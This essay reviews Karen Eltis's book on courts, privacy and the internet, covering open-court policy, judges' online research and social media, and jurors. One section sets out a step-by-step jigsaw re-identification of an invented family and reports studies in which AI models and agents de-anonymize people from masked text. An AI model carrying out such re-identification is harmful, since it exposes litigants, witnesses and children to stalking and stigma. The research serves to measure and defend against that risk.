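# Karen Eltis's Courts, Litigants and the Digital Age: its arguments, its editions and its use

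## What is the book, and how do its two editions differ?

*Courts, Litigants and the Digital Age* is a short book by the Canadian law professor Karen Eltis about how the internet affects courts. Most of it concerns what judges may look up online, what they may post, and what strangers can find out about them. The rest concerns litigants and witnesses whose private lives end up in court files, and jurors who search the web during a trial. Irwin Law of Toronto published the first edition in February 2012 and a second in April 2016.

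Eltis is a full professor in the Civil Law Section of the University of Ottawa's law faculty, according to the university's profile, *Karen Eltis*. She trained in both of Canada's legal traditions, the common law that most provinces use and the civil law of Quebec, and her argument about privacy borrows from civil law. She also served as senior adviser to the National Judicial Institute, which educates Canadian judges. According to the author's note to the 2016 edition, her work there covered technology, ethics and bijuralism, the coexistence of two legal traditions in one country.

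She had left that post by 2011, when she published *The Judicial System in the Digital Age* in the McGill Law Journal. In the article, which covers much of the same ground as the book, Eltis complained that the effect of technology on courts had "evaded scholarly inquiry almost entirely". The book's first chapter opens with nearly the same list of problems as the article.

### Open courts and practical obscurity

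Canadian courts start from the open court principle, the rule that hearings and court records are public unless there is a strong reason to restrict them. The Canadian Judicial Council's *Model Policy for Access to Court Records in Canada* (2005) gives the usual reasons for the rule: openness supports public confidence in the courts, helps people understand how they work, and keeps judges accountable. With paper records, anyone who could get to the court registry could ask a clerk for the whole file on a case, unless a statute or a sealing order (a court order that closes all or part of a file to the public) restricted access.

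In a hypothetical but ordinary divorce in 1990, a couple fight over custody and money. Their court file holds their address, their finances, a doctor's letter about their daughter, and affidavits (sworn written statements) in which each describes the other's drinking, debts and temper. No judge has sealed any of it, so it is all public. Almost nobody reads it, because a curious neighbour would have to know the case existed, find out which courthouse held the file, and go there during office hours to ask for it.

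Lawyers call that accidental protection "practical obscurity". Eltis takes the phrase from the US Supreme Court's 1989 decision in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*.

Once the same file is on a searchable website, an employer who knows nothing about the divorce can find the affidavits in a second by searching for the father's name. The rule about who may read the file is the same as in 1990, but reading it no longer takes the effort that had kept the family's affairs private.

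In June 2002, Alberta's Court of Queen's Bench stopped posting any of its family law decisions online. Austin and Pelletier explain in *Synthesis of the Comments on JTAC's Discussion Paper on Open Courts* that many of those cases arose under the federal Divorce Act, which does not ban publication of the families' details.

Bailey and Burkell point out in *Revisiting the Open Court Principle in an Era of Online Publication* that practical obscurity shielded witnesses and litigants but also made it hard for the public to read judgments and understand the law. A court that restored it would protect divorcing couples, but would make it hard again for students, journalists and people who cannot afford a lawyer to read judgments.

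### What Canadian courts had worked out by 2005

By the time Eltis wrote, the Canadian Judicial Council, a national body of senior judges, had spent several years on policy for electronic records. In March 2002 Chief Justice Donald Brenner of the Supreme Court of British Columbia and his law officer, Judith Hoffman, wrote a first report on electronic filing and privacy. The Council's technology committee built on it in a discussion paper, released in September 2003, with 33 conclusions, including that the right to open courts generally outweighs the right to privacy. The paper did not propose a model policy, which the committee thought inappropriate before wider consultation (Canadian Judicial Council, 2003).

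Governments, judges, lawyers, academics and the media sent replies until April 2004. Respondents strongly agreed that openness comes first, and broadly agreed that the public should not have remote access to the contents of every court record or a right to run unrestricted bulk searches. They disagreed about docket information, the court's index of its cases, partly because courts differed on what a docket includes. Lisa Austin, a law professor at the University of Toronto, and Frédéric Pelletier, an editor at the legal database CanLII, summarized the replies and drafted a policy, which the Council approved in September 2005.

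Under the policy, every record remains presumptively public at the courthouse. Online, the public gets judgments and most docket information, where the technology allows. Everything else stays off the open web, with two exceptions. An individual court may post categories of document that carry little risk of misuse, and a user may sign an agreement with the court for wider remote access. *Judicial Council Recommends Limited Net Access to Court Records* (2005), a blog summary from that October, lists affidavits, motion records and pleadings among the filings kept off the web. It also lists phone numbers, addresses and social insurance numbers as details that courts should delete from publicly accessible documents.

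For the hypothetical divorce, this means the judgment goes online without the couple's address, the docket shows that the case existed, and the affidavits about drinking and debts stay offline at the courthouse.

The Council also set out three conditions that must be met before a court may restrict access. There must be a serious risk to privacy, security or another important interest, such as the proper administration of justice. The restriction must limit openness as little as possible, and its benefits must outweigh the damage to openness. Austin and Pelletier adapted this proportionality test from the Dagenais/Mentuck test, which the Supreme Court of Canada had developed for publication bans.

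The drafters added attention to purpose. When weighing benefits against harms, a court should consider whether people can get the information some other way and whether online access would serve the purposes of open courts. It serves them when people use it to check a judge's reasoning, but not when they use it for commercial data mining, identity theft or stalking. Paper files had mostly kept such uses in check because searching and combining them took too much effort. The Canadian Judicial Council adopted neither of the two courses the drafters saw as obvious: putting everything online or rebuilding the old obstacles in software.

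The Council's policy did not bind any court, but was offered as a basis for courts to write their own. The Supreme Court of Canada (2015), for instance, has its own access policy, which took effect in March 2015 and replaced one from February 2009.

In her 2011 article, Eltis credited the Council with recognizing the problem but complained that it had mostly carried the paper-era presumption of openness over to the internet. She also complained that redaction often came too late, because the parties are responsible for the documents they file and do not know to ask for anonymity early enough.

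The first complaint is somewhat harsh. Eltis bases it on the 2003 discussion paper, but in the 2005 policy the Council declined to endorse general online access to affidavits and pleadings. The second complaint is stronger, because a rule that relies on litigants to protect themselves works badly for people who do not realize that their file, or the judgment that quotes it, may appear online.

### The seven chapters

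The book is intended for judges, litigants and lawyers. Eltis's *Introduction* to the second edition offers them guidance, according to a summary of it. The chapters run in the same order in both editions. The page counts below are for the second edition and come from a listing of Eltis's *Courts, Litigants, and the Digital Age* for university course packs.

1. "Framing the Issues" (8 pages). What new problems does technology create for judging? Eltis, in *Framing the Issues*, starts with examples such as a party who emails the judge without the other side's knowledge, a draft decision that someone emails by mistake, and court servers that the government owns and runs.
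2. "A 'Body of Precedent Written on the Wind?'" (40 pages). May judges do their own research online, and what happens to a judgment that relies on a web page after the page changes or vanishes? The subtitle mentions "link rot", the process by which web addresses stop working or come to show different content.
3. "The Open-Court Principle, Litigant Privacy, and Electronic Court Records" (27 pages). How much should courts reveal about litigants once anyone can search the files from home?
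4. "'De-anonymization' and 'Re-anonymization'" (7 pages). Does taking the names out of a record still protect the people in it? De-anonymization means working out who they are anyway, usually by combining the record with other information. Eltis's chapter on de-anonymization begins with the eagerness of courts and tribunals to digitize, and with Quebec, where the law requires public bodies that decide cases to send their reasoned decisions to a legal publisher for distribution.
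5. "'Googling' the Judge and the Perception of Impartiality" (23 pages). What may judges say and do outside court when a litigant can look it all up? At stake is the appearance of impartiality, the requirement that a reasonable observer would see the judge as unbiased, whatever the judge in fact thinks.
6. "Facebook, Social Networking, and the Appearance of Impropriety" (27 pages). Should judges use social media, and what do courts in Canada and the United States allow? The subtitle gives Eltis's short answer: "For Judges Less Is More".
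7. "Social Networking and Cyber Research Undermining the Jury System" (12 pages). Is a verdict still valid if jurors have searched for information about the case or used social networks during the trial?

A three-page conclusion follows, then an appendix that reprints a memorandum to the chief judges of the United States courts on citing and preserving internet material.

The book is mainly for and about judges, and less about privacy, although the privacy chapters contain its most ambitious theoretical claim. The chapter lengths show this focus more clearly than the title does. Of the 144 pages in the seven chapters, 90 are in chapters 2, 5 and 6, which deal with judges' own research, reputation and social media. The two chapters on litigants' records take up 34 pages, and 12 pages cover jurors.

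### What changed in 2016

The contents lists of Eltis's 2012 and 2016 editions differ in only two chapter titles, both slightly. "The Open-Court Principle" became "The Open Courts Principle", and the subtitle of chapter 5 now refers to "the Internet" instead of "Internet Search Engines". Both editions have an introduction, a conclusion called "A Final Word" and an appendix.

The second edition is longer than the first. A library catalogue lists the first edition with 12 preliminary pages and 135 numbered ones. The bookseller Blackwell's lists the second, *Courts, Litigants, and the Digital Age* (University of Toronto Press, 2025), at 208 pages. That total probably includes the preliminary pages, so the book grew by about two fifths, from 147 pages to 208.

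According to Irwin Law's description of the second edition, the extra pages cover the "right to be forgotten", freedom of digital speech, online intimidation, the anonymity of litigants and the protection of privacy more generally. The right to be forgotten is a claim to have personal information removed from the web or from search results once it is no longer relevant. Apart from that list, the text is nearly identical to the publisher's description of the first edition. The only other change is at the end, where the 2016 version adds that the book proposes approaches based on proportionality.

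Eltis had covered some of the listed topics before 2016. The first edition has two chapters on litigants' privacy and anonymity, and her 2011 article discusses intimidation, describing how criminals used online court files to expose cooperating witnesses. On these topics, the second edition probably adds newer cases and fuller treatment. The right to be forgotten and freedom of digital speech are more likely to be new subjects, since neither appears in the 2012 description or in any chapter title. Eltis added no chapters, so the new material must be in the existing ones or in the introduction, which at 16 pages is twice as long as chapter 1.

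The proportionality language is also less new than the publisher's wording suggests. The Council had based its 2005 policy on the same kind of test, and Eltis discussed the Dagenais/Mentuck version of it in 2011.

On 8 July 2024 University of Toronto Press (2024) announced that it had acquired the assets of Irwin Law, the book's previous publisher. It now sells the second edition in paperback and as an e-book. Blackwell's dates the paperback 15 April 2025, but this is not a new edition, since the ISBN matches the 2016 paperback and the listing still labels it "2nd ed."

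Eltis's *Courts, Litigants, and the Digital Age* appears to have no third edition. Library, bookseller and publisher listings show only the 2012 and 2016 editions, and the current e-book is also the second edition. The new owner does update Irwin titles. *New Canadian Conflicts Text* (2025), a notice on a website about private international law, reports a third edition of Stephen Pitel's *Conflict of Laws*, whose second edition also came out in 2016. A judge or student who buys Eltis's book in 2026 is therefore reading a text more than ten years old.

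## Why does the book say online records change the balance between openness and privacy?

In chapters 3 and 4, Eltis argues that putting court records online can discourage people from using the courts. Courts publish their decisions, and sometimes the filings behind them, so that the public can check their work. Once that material is online, anyone in the world can search it and the court cannot take it back. This gives people with something painful to disclose a reason not to sue or testify, or to settle a good claim early. If enough of them stay away, publication defeats its purpose, so a court that protects privacy also protects people's access to it.

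Eltis developed this argument in her 2011 article, which is the source of most of the cases and reasoning that follow. Christina Spiesel, an American scholar who reviewed the first edition, found the same argument in the book. In the book, Eltis tells judges that courts are publishers and that litigants may hesitate to use them for fear of worldwide exposure.

### Paper and the net

The article's section comparing paper and online files begins with the loss of practical obscurity, but Eltis gives more weight to the court's loss of control over its own documents. Once a file is online, a judge who cuts a paragraph can correct only the court's copy, whereas a paper file had few other copies.

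Eltis's example is an Israeli case from 2007. A man who kept his sexual orientation secret sued a gay dating site because it would not delete posts by a former lover. He alleged that the posts revealed who he was and spread falsehoods about his HIV status. The court's system automatically put his pleadings online, including the details he was suing over. His lawyer asked for redactions and the judge promptly ordered them, but the first version was already circulating and nobody could trace it. Eltis concedes that the lawyer was presumably partly to blame for not realizing in time that the court would post the claim.

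She also argues that more information can leave the public worse informed. Someone who searches for a litigant's name finds fragments from many places, some of them false or about another person, and forms a picture of the litigant that no court has tested. She says transparency now depends on accuracy and relevance, so it requires "triage".

This is the weakest step in the argument. An affidavit may well be full of lies, but a reader finds that out from the judgment and the rest of the file. If courts do the triage, they choose which evidence about their own work the public sees, which is what the open court principle exists to prevent. Eltis repeatedly says she does not dispute the priority of open courts, but the article does not explain who would check the courts' selection.

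### Do people really stay away?

Eltis's main example of deterrence is a 2007 Quebec case, *J.L. v. A.N.* A woman sued a partner who had infected her with a sexually transmitted disease after allegedly hiding that he had it. She asked the court to remove the details that identified her. The judge refused because the case was an ordinary civil suit, not a family case, and so was not exceptional enough. Eltis infers that other women in her position may not sue, because they know that employers, landlords and suitors can find the judgment.

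That is an inference, and the plaintiff in the case did sue. A US example comes closer to showing real pressure. A drug defendant in New Mexico agreed to testify against his co-defendants, and his plea agreement became available on PACER, the US federal courts' online records service. It then appeared on whosarat.com, a site that claimed to have exposed more than 4,300 cooperating witnesses and undercover agents. The co-defendants put the pages on utility poles and windshields in his neighbourhood and mailed them to residents. Eltis accepts that criminals could reach witnesses before the internet, but she argues that online records make it much easier.

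The Supreme Court of Canada accepted a version of the deterrence argument in *A.B. v. Bragg Communications* (2012). A girl asked to proceed anonymously in seeking to make an internet provider reveal who had created a fake Facebook profile of her. Justice Abella reasoned that victims of sexualized online bullying might not seek help if courts did not protect their privacy, and that naming young victims could discourage reporting. But the Department of Justice Canada points out in a review of the case law that Abella did not require evidence of harm, because she treated harm as inherent in the girl's age. Eltis can therefore cite the decision as legal authority for her premise, but it provides no data and concerns a child.

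Vermeys, in *Privacy v. Transparency*, shares Eltis's fear and adds that people may turn to private arbitration, but reports that nobody had published a Canadian study of how much privacy people expect once their information is in a court file. Vermeys relies instead on an anecdote about the City of Victoria, which put property assessments on its website and took them down after one day because residents complained, even though the same information had always been available on paper at city hall. The episode suggests that people mind online exposure, but it doesn't show that they give up legal claims to avoid it.

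No study yet seems to have counted the claims people never bring, and one would be difficult to design because those people leave no court record. The premise that online records deter people from going to court is plausible for the kinds of case Eltis picks, such as those involving sexual health or informants, but it is a guess for ordinary contract disputes.

### Privacy as control

Eltis partly blames judges' reluctance to grant anonymity on a narrow idea of privacy. She argues that the common law derived this idea from property. The saying that a man's home is his castle goes back to an English case of 1604, and courts still tend to think of privacy as seclusion, a space others may not enter. They also ask how much privacy a person could reasonably expect, and that amount shrinks each time people get used to a new intrusion. Neither approach gives much protection to a litigant, whose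 information is in a public file.

In the civil law tradition, privacy is one of the personality rights, which protect a person's dignity, reputation and private life. People have these rights because they are persons, regardless of what they own or where they are. Eltis explains this with a contrast borrowed from French, between *être* (being) and *avoir* (having). As Spiesel quotes the book, Eltis describes an invasion of privacy as a "loss of meaningful control over the integrity of information" and proposes a hybrid of the two traditions.

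If privacy means seclusion, the plaintiff in the Quebec case lost hers when she filed her claim, but if it means control, she still has an interest in what happens to the information afterwards. She can accept that the judge, the defendant and a reporter in the courtroom know her diagnosis and still object when it becomes the top search result for her name.

Judges already have discretion to protect litigants, and Eltis hopes they will use it more readily once they stop seeing each use as a sacrifice of openness.

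Her own examples suggest that the concept may not be enough. *J.L.* is a Quebec decision, and Quebec's civil law already recognized personality rights. In a 1992 case she also discusses, the Quebec Court of Appeal refused to let a hemophiliac with HIV use a pseudonym because allowing it would show a "retrograde attitude" to the disease. Perhaps the judges treated court openness as a constitutional matter, governed by the same rules as in the rest of Canada, and kept personality rights for disputes between private parties. Civil law countries also differed. Eltis notes that the highest courts of France and Belgium were anonymizing decisions for the internet, while Switzerland's had not yet started. The Supreme Court of Canada did later connect privacy in court files with dignity, in *Sherman Estate v. Donovan* (2021).

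### How a litigant without a name gets one back

Many courts respond to the privacy risks of online records by publishing judgments without names. Eltis questions this safeguard in chapter 4. Her 2011 article briefly gives one reason, which is that background details alone can identify someone in a small town.

An invented custody case shows how. The judgment calls the parents M. and F. and does not name their town. It mentions that M. opened the only veterinary clinic in a lakeside town in 2019, that F. coached junior hockey until the league suspended him in March 2023, and that one of their nine-year-old twins has a rare blood disorder. A curious reader could proceed like this:

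1. Search for veterinary clinics that opened in lakeside towns in 2019. This leaves three candidates.
2. Search the local newspapers of those three towns for a suspended hockey coach. One has a story from March 2023, with his name.
3. Look for the coach's surname together with the blood disorder. A fundraising page for a boy's treatment turns up, with a photograph of twins and their mother, the vet.
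4. Return to the judgment and read the rest of it, now knowing whose drinking, debts and psychological assessments it describes.

No single one of those details would identify the family. The judge also had reasons to include them. The clinic's income affects child support, the suspension bears on the father's conduct, and the boy's illness affects where he should live. If the judge cut them all, nobody could follow the decision.

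English lawyers call this jigsaw identification. Legal Futures reported in *AI helping judges avoid jigsaw identification and inconsistencies* that English judges now use AI to suggest changes when they anonymize a judgment. The judge can reject the suggestions and remains responsible for the final text. Sir Colin Birss, the Chancellor of the High Court, called anonymization a particular issue in family cases.

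### Does AI make it easier?

People could sometimes de-anonymize court decisions without AI. In a 2023 experiment, Deuber, Keuchen and Christin asked 54 law students to try this on 50 published German decisions. Every anonymization technique proved vulnerable, initials most of all. Belgium's high court, one of Eltis's examples of good practice, used initials.

A later German test was more reassuring. *Assessing deanonymisation risk in unstructured text* (Evert, 2025) describes how six people tried to deanonymise ten district court decisions, with 35 minutes for each. The researchers had picked decisions with many indirect clues, yet nobody identified a private individual. The attackers did identify an insurance company and a city, but they also made many false identifications. In a separate set of 17 more prominent, thoroughly anonymized cases, a few attacks succeeded, mostly because the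 press had covered the case, just as a newspaper story identifies the father in the invented case. The students' 2023 sample had leaned towards higher courts, so ordinary disputes may well be safer than those results suggest.

Early tests also found limits to AI's ability to re-identify people in judgments. Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus (2023) found that language models struggled to do so in Swiss rulings. In *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation*, Charpentier and Lison (2025) gave a small model 127 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights with personal details masked. With access to general material such as case summaries and legal reports, the model recovered at best about 15% of the masked details, and under 8% of direct identifiers such as names. When it could also search the original judgments, it recovered up to 57% of all masked details and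 81% of direct identifiers.

Eltis warned in 2011 that late redaction leaves anonymized versions online alongside unedited ones. Charpentier and Lison call such access to the originals a worst case, and their result supports her warning, since masking the official copy does little once a full copy is in circulation.

AI agents that search the web for themselves are much better at identifying people. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) removed the identifying details from the profiles of 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, then asked an agent to identify them. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) tested 15 model configurations on 822 synthetic interviews based on real people, and the best five each identified almost half. Masking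 names and similar details gave little protection. In a sample of interviews where agents had already identified the person, at least one agent still succeeded on 85% after masking.

Neither of these 2026 studies used court records, and both relied on people who had put a good deal about themselves online, which many litigants have not done. Ochs and Habernal (2026), in *The Conundrum of Research on Attacking PII*, also question whether experiments on attacking anonymized text are inherently flawed in their design. The risk to a typical family litigant therefore remains unknown. Still, the hours of searching required used to protect the invented couple, and a stranger may now be able to do the same search for a few dollars.

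### What Eltis wants courts to do

According to Spiesel, the book recommends that courts accept an affirmative obligation to protect privacy and that judges take their time before posting opinions. Timing matters because in both the Israeli case and the Quebec case, the request to remove details came late. A court with that obligation would look for such details before publishing, even if no one had asked.

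Proportionality is supposed to keep that duty from overriding the open court principle. In the invented custody case, sealing the judgment would go too far, because the public could no longer see the judge's reasoning. Removing the names would withhold very little from the public. The judge might also write "a disciplinary matter at work" instead of describing the hockey suspension, if the reasoning would still be clear. None of this needs new law, and in *Conclusion* Eltis suggests working with existing frameworks.

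The American article *Privacy and Court Records* gives lawyers and litigants more of the responsibility for keeping highly sensitive material out of the file unless it is relevant. That would help, and would spare court staff from screening thousands of filings. But in Eltis's cases, lawyers noticed the danger only after publication.

Her own remedy also has a gap, because it works best for judgments, where judges can choose their words. Vermeys points out that editing a motion or evidence damages the document's integrity and can make evidence inadmissible. Vermeys would instead limit what people can search for. A Quebec statute already requires this in principle. Where a public document contains personal information, extensive search functions must serve only the purpose for which the document is public.

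### Did the litigant give up privacy by suing?

One objection is that people who go to court have accepted publicity. In *Attorney General of Nova Scotia v. MacIntyre* (1982), Justice Dickson of the Supreme Court of Canada wrote that the "sensibilities of the individuals involved" are generally no reason to exclude the public. Mondaq's *Public justice or the right to anonymity an equitable balance*, an article about Quebec law, says that a citizen who sues over a matter of public concern waives some privacy for the common good. The objection has some force, because a plaintiff asks a public institution to use its power against somebody else, and the public has an interest in seeing why it does so.

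In *Lac d'Amiante* (2001), the same court made clear that any waiver is partial. The case concerned discovery, when parties question each other before trial. Masthead, a Canadian magazine-industry site, quotes the court as explaining that this questioning is not part of the court record and generally remains in the private sphere. Confidentiality ends when the other side uses the answers in its own case. A litigant therefore loses privacy in stages as the case moves into open court.

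Eltis does not discuss waiver by name in the 2011 article, but she largely answers the argument. She relies on another passage of *MacIntyre*, in which Dickson says that courts have a protecting power over their own records and can deny access when someone might use them for an improper purpose. She also argues that a rule can outlive the facts that justified it. On that view, people who sued in 1982 accepted that a neighbour might read their files at the courthouse, but they never agreed to have those files appear in search engines.

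That reply gets weaker over time. Anyone who sues in 2026 with a competent lawyer knows that the judgment will probably go online, so it is harder to say that they agreed only to the old kind of publicity. But that knowledge also strengthens the deterrence argument, because people who understand the exposure can decide to stay out of court. The waiver objection also never applied to people in the file who did not sue, such as the witnesses and the twins in the custody case.

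### The trade in personal data

Spiesel admired the book but doubted that Eltis's hybrid of common law and civil law was achievable. Companies, at least in the United States, make money by gathering and circulating personal information, and Spiesel thought this could make the proposal very difficult to carry out.

Globe24h, a Romanian company, illustrates Eltis's concern. The legal database CanLII stops outside search engines from indexing the text of its decisions, but Vermeys recounts that Globe24h copied decisions from legal websites and let at least twenty search engines, including Google, index them. One man whose details surfaced this way sued SOQUIJ, the Quebec agency that distributes court decisions, for not redacting them, but the court dismissed the case for failure to appear. Canadian privacy law lets organizations collect some publicly available information without consent if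 they use it for a purpose directly related to the reason it appears in the record. Vermeys thinks unrestricted online access could turn this exception into a loophole, because data mining is hard to monitor.

Eltis does not answer this directly in her 2011 article. She describes certain personality rights as inalienable, which would mean that no business can acquire a person's dignity along with the data. But Spiesel doubted North Americans would adopt this principle, so it does not settle much. A more practical answer is that a court needs no one's permission to anonymize a judgment before releasing it, and companies like Globe24h can then copy only the anonymized version. If the judgment has already been released with names, a Canadian judge would need the cooperation of a company in Romania to remove them from its copy.

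## What does the book advise about judges and jurors online?

Eltis advises judges to be wary of what they find online and to keep copies of anything they rely on. She also wants them to post little, and in the first edition she told them to stay off social media if they could. Canadian ethics guidance for judges now treats online research at least as strictly as the book does, but it is more relaxed about social media.

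### Judges who look things up

Suppose a woman sues a shop after falling on its steps, which she says were icy at eight in the morning. Nobody gives evidence about the temperature. That evening the judge checks a weather website, reads that the town stayed above freezing all day, and concludes that she made up the story about the ice. The reading came from an airport twenty kilometres away and much nearer the sea. Her lawyer could easily have pointed that out, but never learned of the search.

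The judge in this invented case was unintentionally unfair. A trial tests facts by letting each side challenge them, and neither side had a chance to challenge the one this judge found. A judge who goes looking for facts can also seem to be doing one side's work.

Chapter 2 adds that people who read a judgment later may be unable to check its online sources. Judges give reasons so that an appeal court, or anyone else, can retrace their thinking. If those reasons rest on a Wikipedia article, somebody may have rewritten it since, and any other web page may have disappeared through link rot. While writing her review of the book, Spiesel was following a Kentucky case through news reports and found that a page with a crucial piece of evidence was no longer available.

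In a passage that Spiesel quotes, Eltis writes that web sources' lack of authority and permanence "effectively cripples the Internet's ability to tell courts anything of real substance". That goes too far, since Statistics Canada publishes its census results online and courts publish their own judgments there, and neither is less reliable for it. The criticism fits much better with pages that anyone can edit or that have no identifiable author.

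Her practical advice is milder. Judges should keep paper copies of online material they cite or use as background, and should be very careful with Wikipedia. Spiesel points out that people reading the judgment may still be unable to see those copies. A judge could fix that by attaching the page to the judgment or putting it in the court file. But a copy only helps people check the source afterwards. In the case of the icy steps, a printout kept by the judge would not have helped the plaintiff answer the weather page.

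Current guidance concentrates on fairness to the parties. In its *Ethical Principles for Judges*, revised in 2021, the Canadian Judicial Council advises federally appointed judges to avoid "inappropriately acquiring or receiving out-of-court information" about the parties, witnesses or issues in a case. The Council adds that other people can now discover such searches more easily. Audet and Paquette (2022) wrote *Guidelines on the use of Social Media by judges* for Quebec's judicial council, which oversees judges of that province's own courts. They tell judges not to seek outside information about the parties or the disputed facts. Judges who are sent such information anyway should share it with the parties and let them comment.

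The Quebec advice addresses the unfairness that paper copies do not fix. But neither council's passage on outside information covers link rot, the disappearance of web pages, so Eltis still offers more on that problem.

The word "inappropriately" also leaves some cases unclear. The Canadian Judicial Council encourages private study and wants judges to understand the lives of the people who appear in court. A judge may therefore read about addiction in general, but should not look up a particular witness's history of it. It is less clear whether a judge may check a medical website to see if a drug causes memory loss when a witness who took it claims to have forgotten something. The safest course is to tell both sides and invite them to respond.

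### Software that watches judges

Chapter 1 raises the question of who can see the trail that research leaves on a court's computers. In her 2011 article, Eltis describes a 2001 protest by US federal judges against software that monitored their internet use. The software was officially meant to keep out viruses and hackers and to stop employees, including judges, from wasting time online. Under the proposed policy, judges would have given up all expectation of privacy on office equipment. The federal courts' policy body was due to discuss the proposal on 11 September 2001, and a more moderate version eventually emerged.

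Eltis is concerned about judicial independence. A judge hearing a claim against the government may feel less free to decide it if the government's technicians can see which precedents the judge has read, or open the draft judgment. Spiesel adds that an early look at a judge's thinking could help one side in the case, almost like insider trading. Software can also count how many cases a judge finishes in a month, and a judge who knows this may hurry a difficult case.

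Canadian courts had already started monitoring by then. In a November 2001 report to the Canadian Judicial Council, 33 percent of respondents said that somebody monitored the internet use of judges or their staff, and 29 percent said the same of dial-in and email use. Only half had been told that monitoring might occur. In 2002 the Council said that nobody may monitor the content of judges' work "under any circumstances", which rules out reading their email, recording their keystrokes or tracking their legal research. It allowed other monitoring only for a clear and justifiable purpose.

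On this point Eltis was supporting a position the Council had taken ten years before the book. The current ethical principles are more general. Under them, judges should watch for threats to the courts' independence, but not every administrative change is one. That qualification makes sense here, because a court that cannot check its own network for intruders leaves its judges' drafts exposed to people more dangerous than a government technician. Some Canadian courts have sought separate servers and technical staff, which let a court guard against both intruders and government access.

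### What strangers find out about a judge

Litigants can also look up judges online. Eltis's main example is the case of Fatima Helow, a Palestinian woman whose asylum claim came before Lady Cosgrove, a Scottish judge. After the ruling, Helow's lawyers googled the judge and found that she belonged to the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists. They argued that her membership made her appear biased, though they did not claim that her decision showed bias. A Scottish court rejected the argument in 2007, and the House of Lords upheld that ruling in 2008.

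Eltis takes the case as a warning that search results can mislead people about judges just as they do about litigants, and that a membership nobody used to notice can now look suspicious. A litigant who wants a different judge can use such results to attack a judge's religion, ethnicity or sex. Eltis fears that judges from some backgrounds could be taken off cases, or even lose appointments, as a result.

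The outcome in *Helow* is more reassuring than Eltis allows, since neither court accepted that membership amounted to bias. But the judge still had her background argued over in two courts. Posting less would not have prevented this, because the lawyers found the information on other people's websites, including the association's. She could have avoided the complaint only by leaving the association, and Eltis regards that kind of pressure on judges as part of the harm.

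The Canadian Judicial Council tells judges not to join groups if doing so would undermine confidence in their impartiality in the mind of a "reasonable and informed person". This standard fits Eltis's view well, because an informed person would know more about the judge than a page of search results shows. The Council also notes that disappointed litigants sometimes see bias where there is none.

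### "For Judges Less Is More"

Eltis's advice on social media changed between the editions. In 2012 she thought it "far preferable" for judges to abstain until clearer guidelines appeared. If they did use it, she suggested a network only for judges and their families. In a 2012 survey by American court information officers, 46 percent of the judges who replied already used social media sites, mostly Facebook.

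She had good reasons for caution, since a litigant who discovers that the judge and the opposing lawyer are Facebook "friends" will wonder what else they share. People also write things online that they would never say aloud, which is called the "online disinhibition effect". In *Does Avoiding Judicial Isolation Outweigh the Risks*, Eltis (2014) asks what happens when judges do this. In one case, a provincial judge in Ottawa complained on Facebook about two colleagues, using their initials, and objected that one of them had reduced a woman's sentence because the woman had cancer. According to *Right here waiting for you*, an article about Australia's guide to judicial conduct, the judge retired in late 2014 and so avoided a disciplinary hearing.

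That same year Eltis softened her advice to abstain. She still called abstinence the ideal but thought that cutting judges off entirely would restrict their freedom of expression too much. She relied on *Bland v. Roberts*, a US case about a sheriff accused of firing people who had supported his election opponent on Facebook. An appeals court held in 2013 that a Facebook "like" is protected speech, comparable to a political sign in the front yard. Eltis promised more concrete guidelines in the second edition, but the chapter kept its subtitle, "For Judges Less Is More".

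*Bland* is an odd basis for advice to Canadian judges, because they have to give up partisan politics on appointment and so may not put up the political sign either. The danger of isolation is a better argument for letting them use social media. As Spiesel describes the book's dilemma, judges who refuse to take part no longer share a culture with the litigants and jurors in their courtrooms. They may also misread the evidence. English judges faced this criticism in 2012, when the actor Stephen Fry complained about a prosecution for a joke on Twitter and said that judges did not understand social media.

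Another of Eltis's examples shows both a benefit and a danger of judges being online. An American lawyer asked Judge Criss to postpone a case because her father had died, but the judge had seen the lawyer's Facebook posts about a week of drinking and parties. A judge without Facebook might have believed her. But the posts were information from outside the courtroom, so on the Quebec approach a judge should raise them openly and let the lawyer explain.

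By 2014, other countries had set different limits on what judges could do online. Judges in England could blog but could not identify themselves as judges, even on a supposedly anonymous blog. An Israeli panel decided that judges could not befriend lawyers on Facebook or LinkedIn.

Canada allows judges to use social media but urges caution. In its 2021 principles, the Canadian Judicial Council asks judges who use it to take great care over what they write, whom they connect with and what they show support for. The Council also warns that "unnecessary isolation from the community does not promote wise or just judgments". In October 2024 it published a separate guide to social media, a 20-page advisory document according to *Canadian Judicial Council rolls out new advisory guidelines for federal judges* (Schmitz, 2024). The Council's announcement listed risks but also benefits, such as keeping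 up with friends and family and learning about a technology that may come up in a case (Canadian Judicial Council, 2024).

New judges should review their existing accounts, and judges should usually leave their title off social media. They should be especially careful about online connections with parties, lawyers and witnesses in their cases. The Council also reminds them that strangers can assemble a detailed profile from scraps of information, which is how the reader in the invented custody case identified the family.

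*Canadian Judicial Council Guidelines on Social Media Use* (2024), a column on the Canadian legal website Slaw, welcomes the guide but finds parts of it too vague. The columnist calls the advice on connections "useless" because it does not distinguish a Facebook friend from a LinkedIn contact, who may only be a former colleague. That criticism is fair, if a little strong. Audet and Paquette handle the point better. They accept that an online "friendship" may mean very little, and remind judges that the usual rules of conduct still apply once it becomes personal. The columnist also wonders why judges who go online to teach the public about courts should have to hide that they are judges.

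Canadian guidance is therefore cautious, like the book, but does not adopt its original preference for staying away. Eltis had tied that preference to the lack of clear guidelines, so her own argument for it is now weaker.

In a later article with Yigal Mersel, which Slaw's *Less Is More?* summarizes, she goes further and argues that judges sometimes have a duty to speak out in defence of the courts. When someone attacks a judge online, lawyers, academics and journalists may not answer. Canadian guidance is more reserved. Quebec judges who face defamatory comments on social media must not reply directly and should refer the matter to the judicial authorities. Federally appointed judges may speak publicly on a controversial matter if it directly affects the courts or their independence, but should do so with restraint.

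### Jurors who search or post

A juror who searches the web does what the judge did in the case of the icy steps, but is less likely to be found out, because a jury gives only its verdict. The judge has to write reasons, which might mention the weather report.

A judge in a robbery trial might exclude the accused's earlier conviction so that the jury will not convict him on his reputation. A juror might then search for his name at home, find an old news story about a robbery, and tell the others about it. The story may be about another man with the same name. The defence lawyer could easily show that, but doesn't know that anyone has read it. If the jury convicts, nobody outside the jury room can tell whether it relied on the evidence or on the news story.

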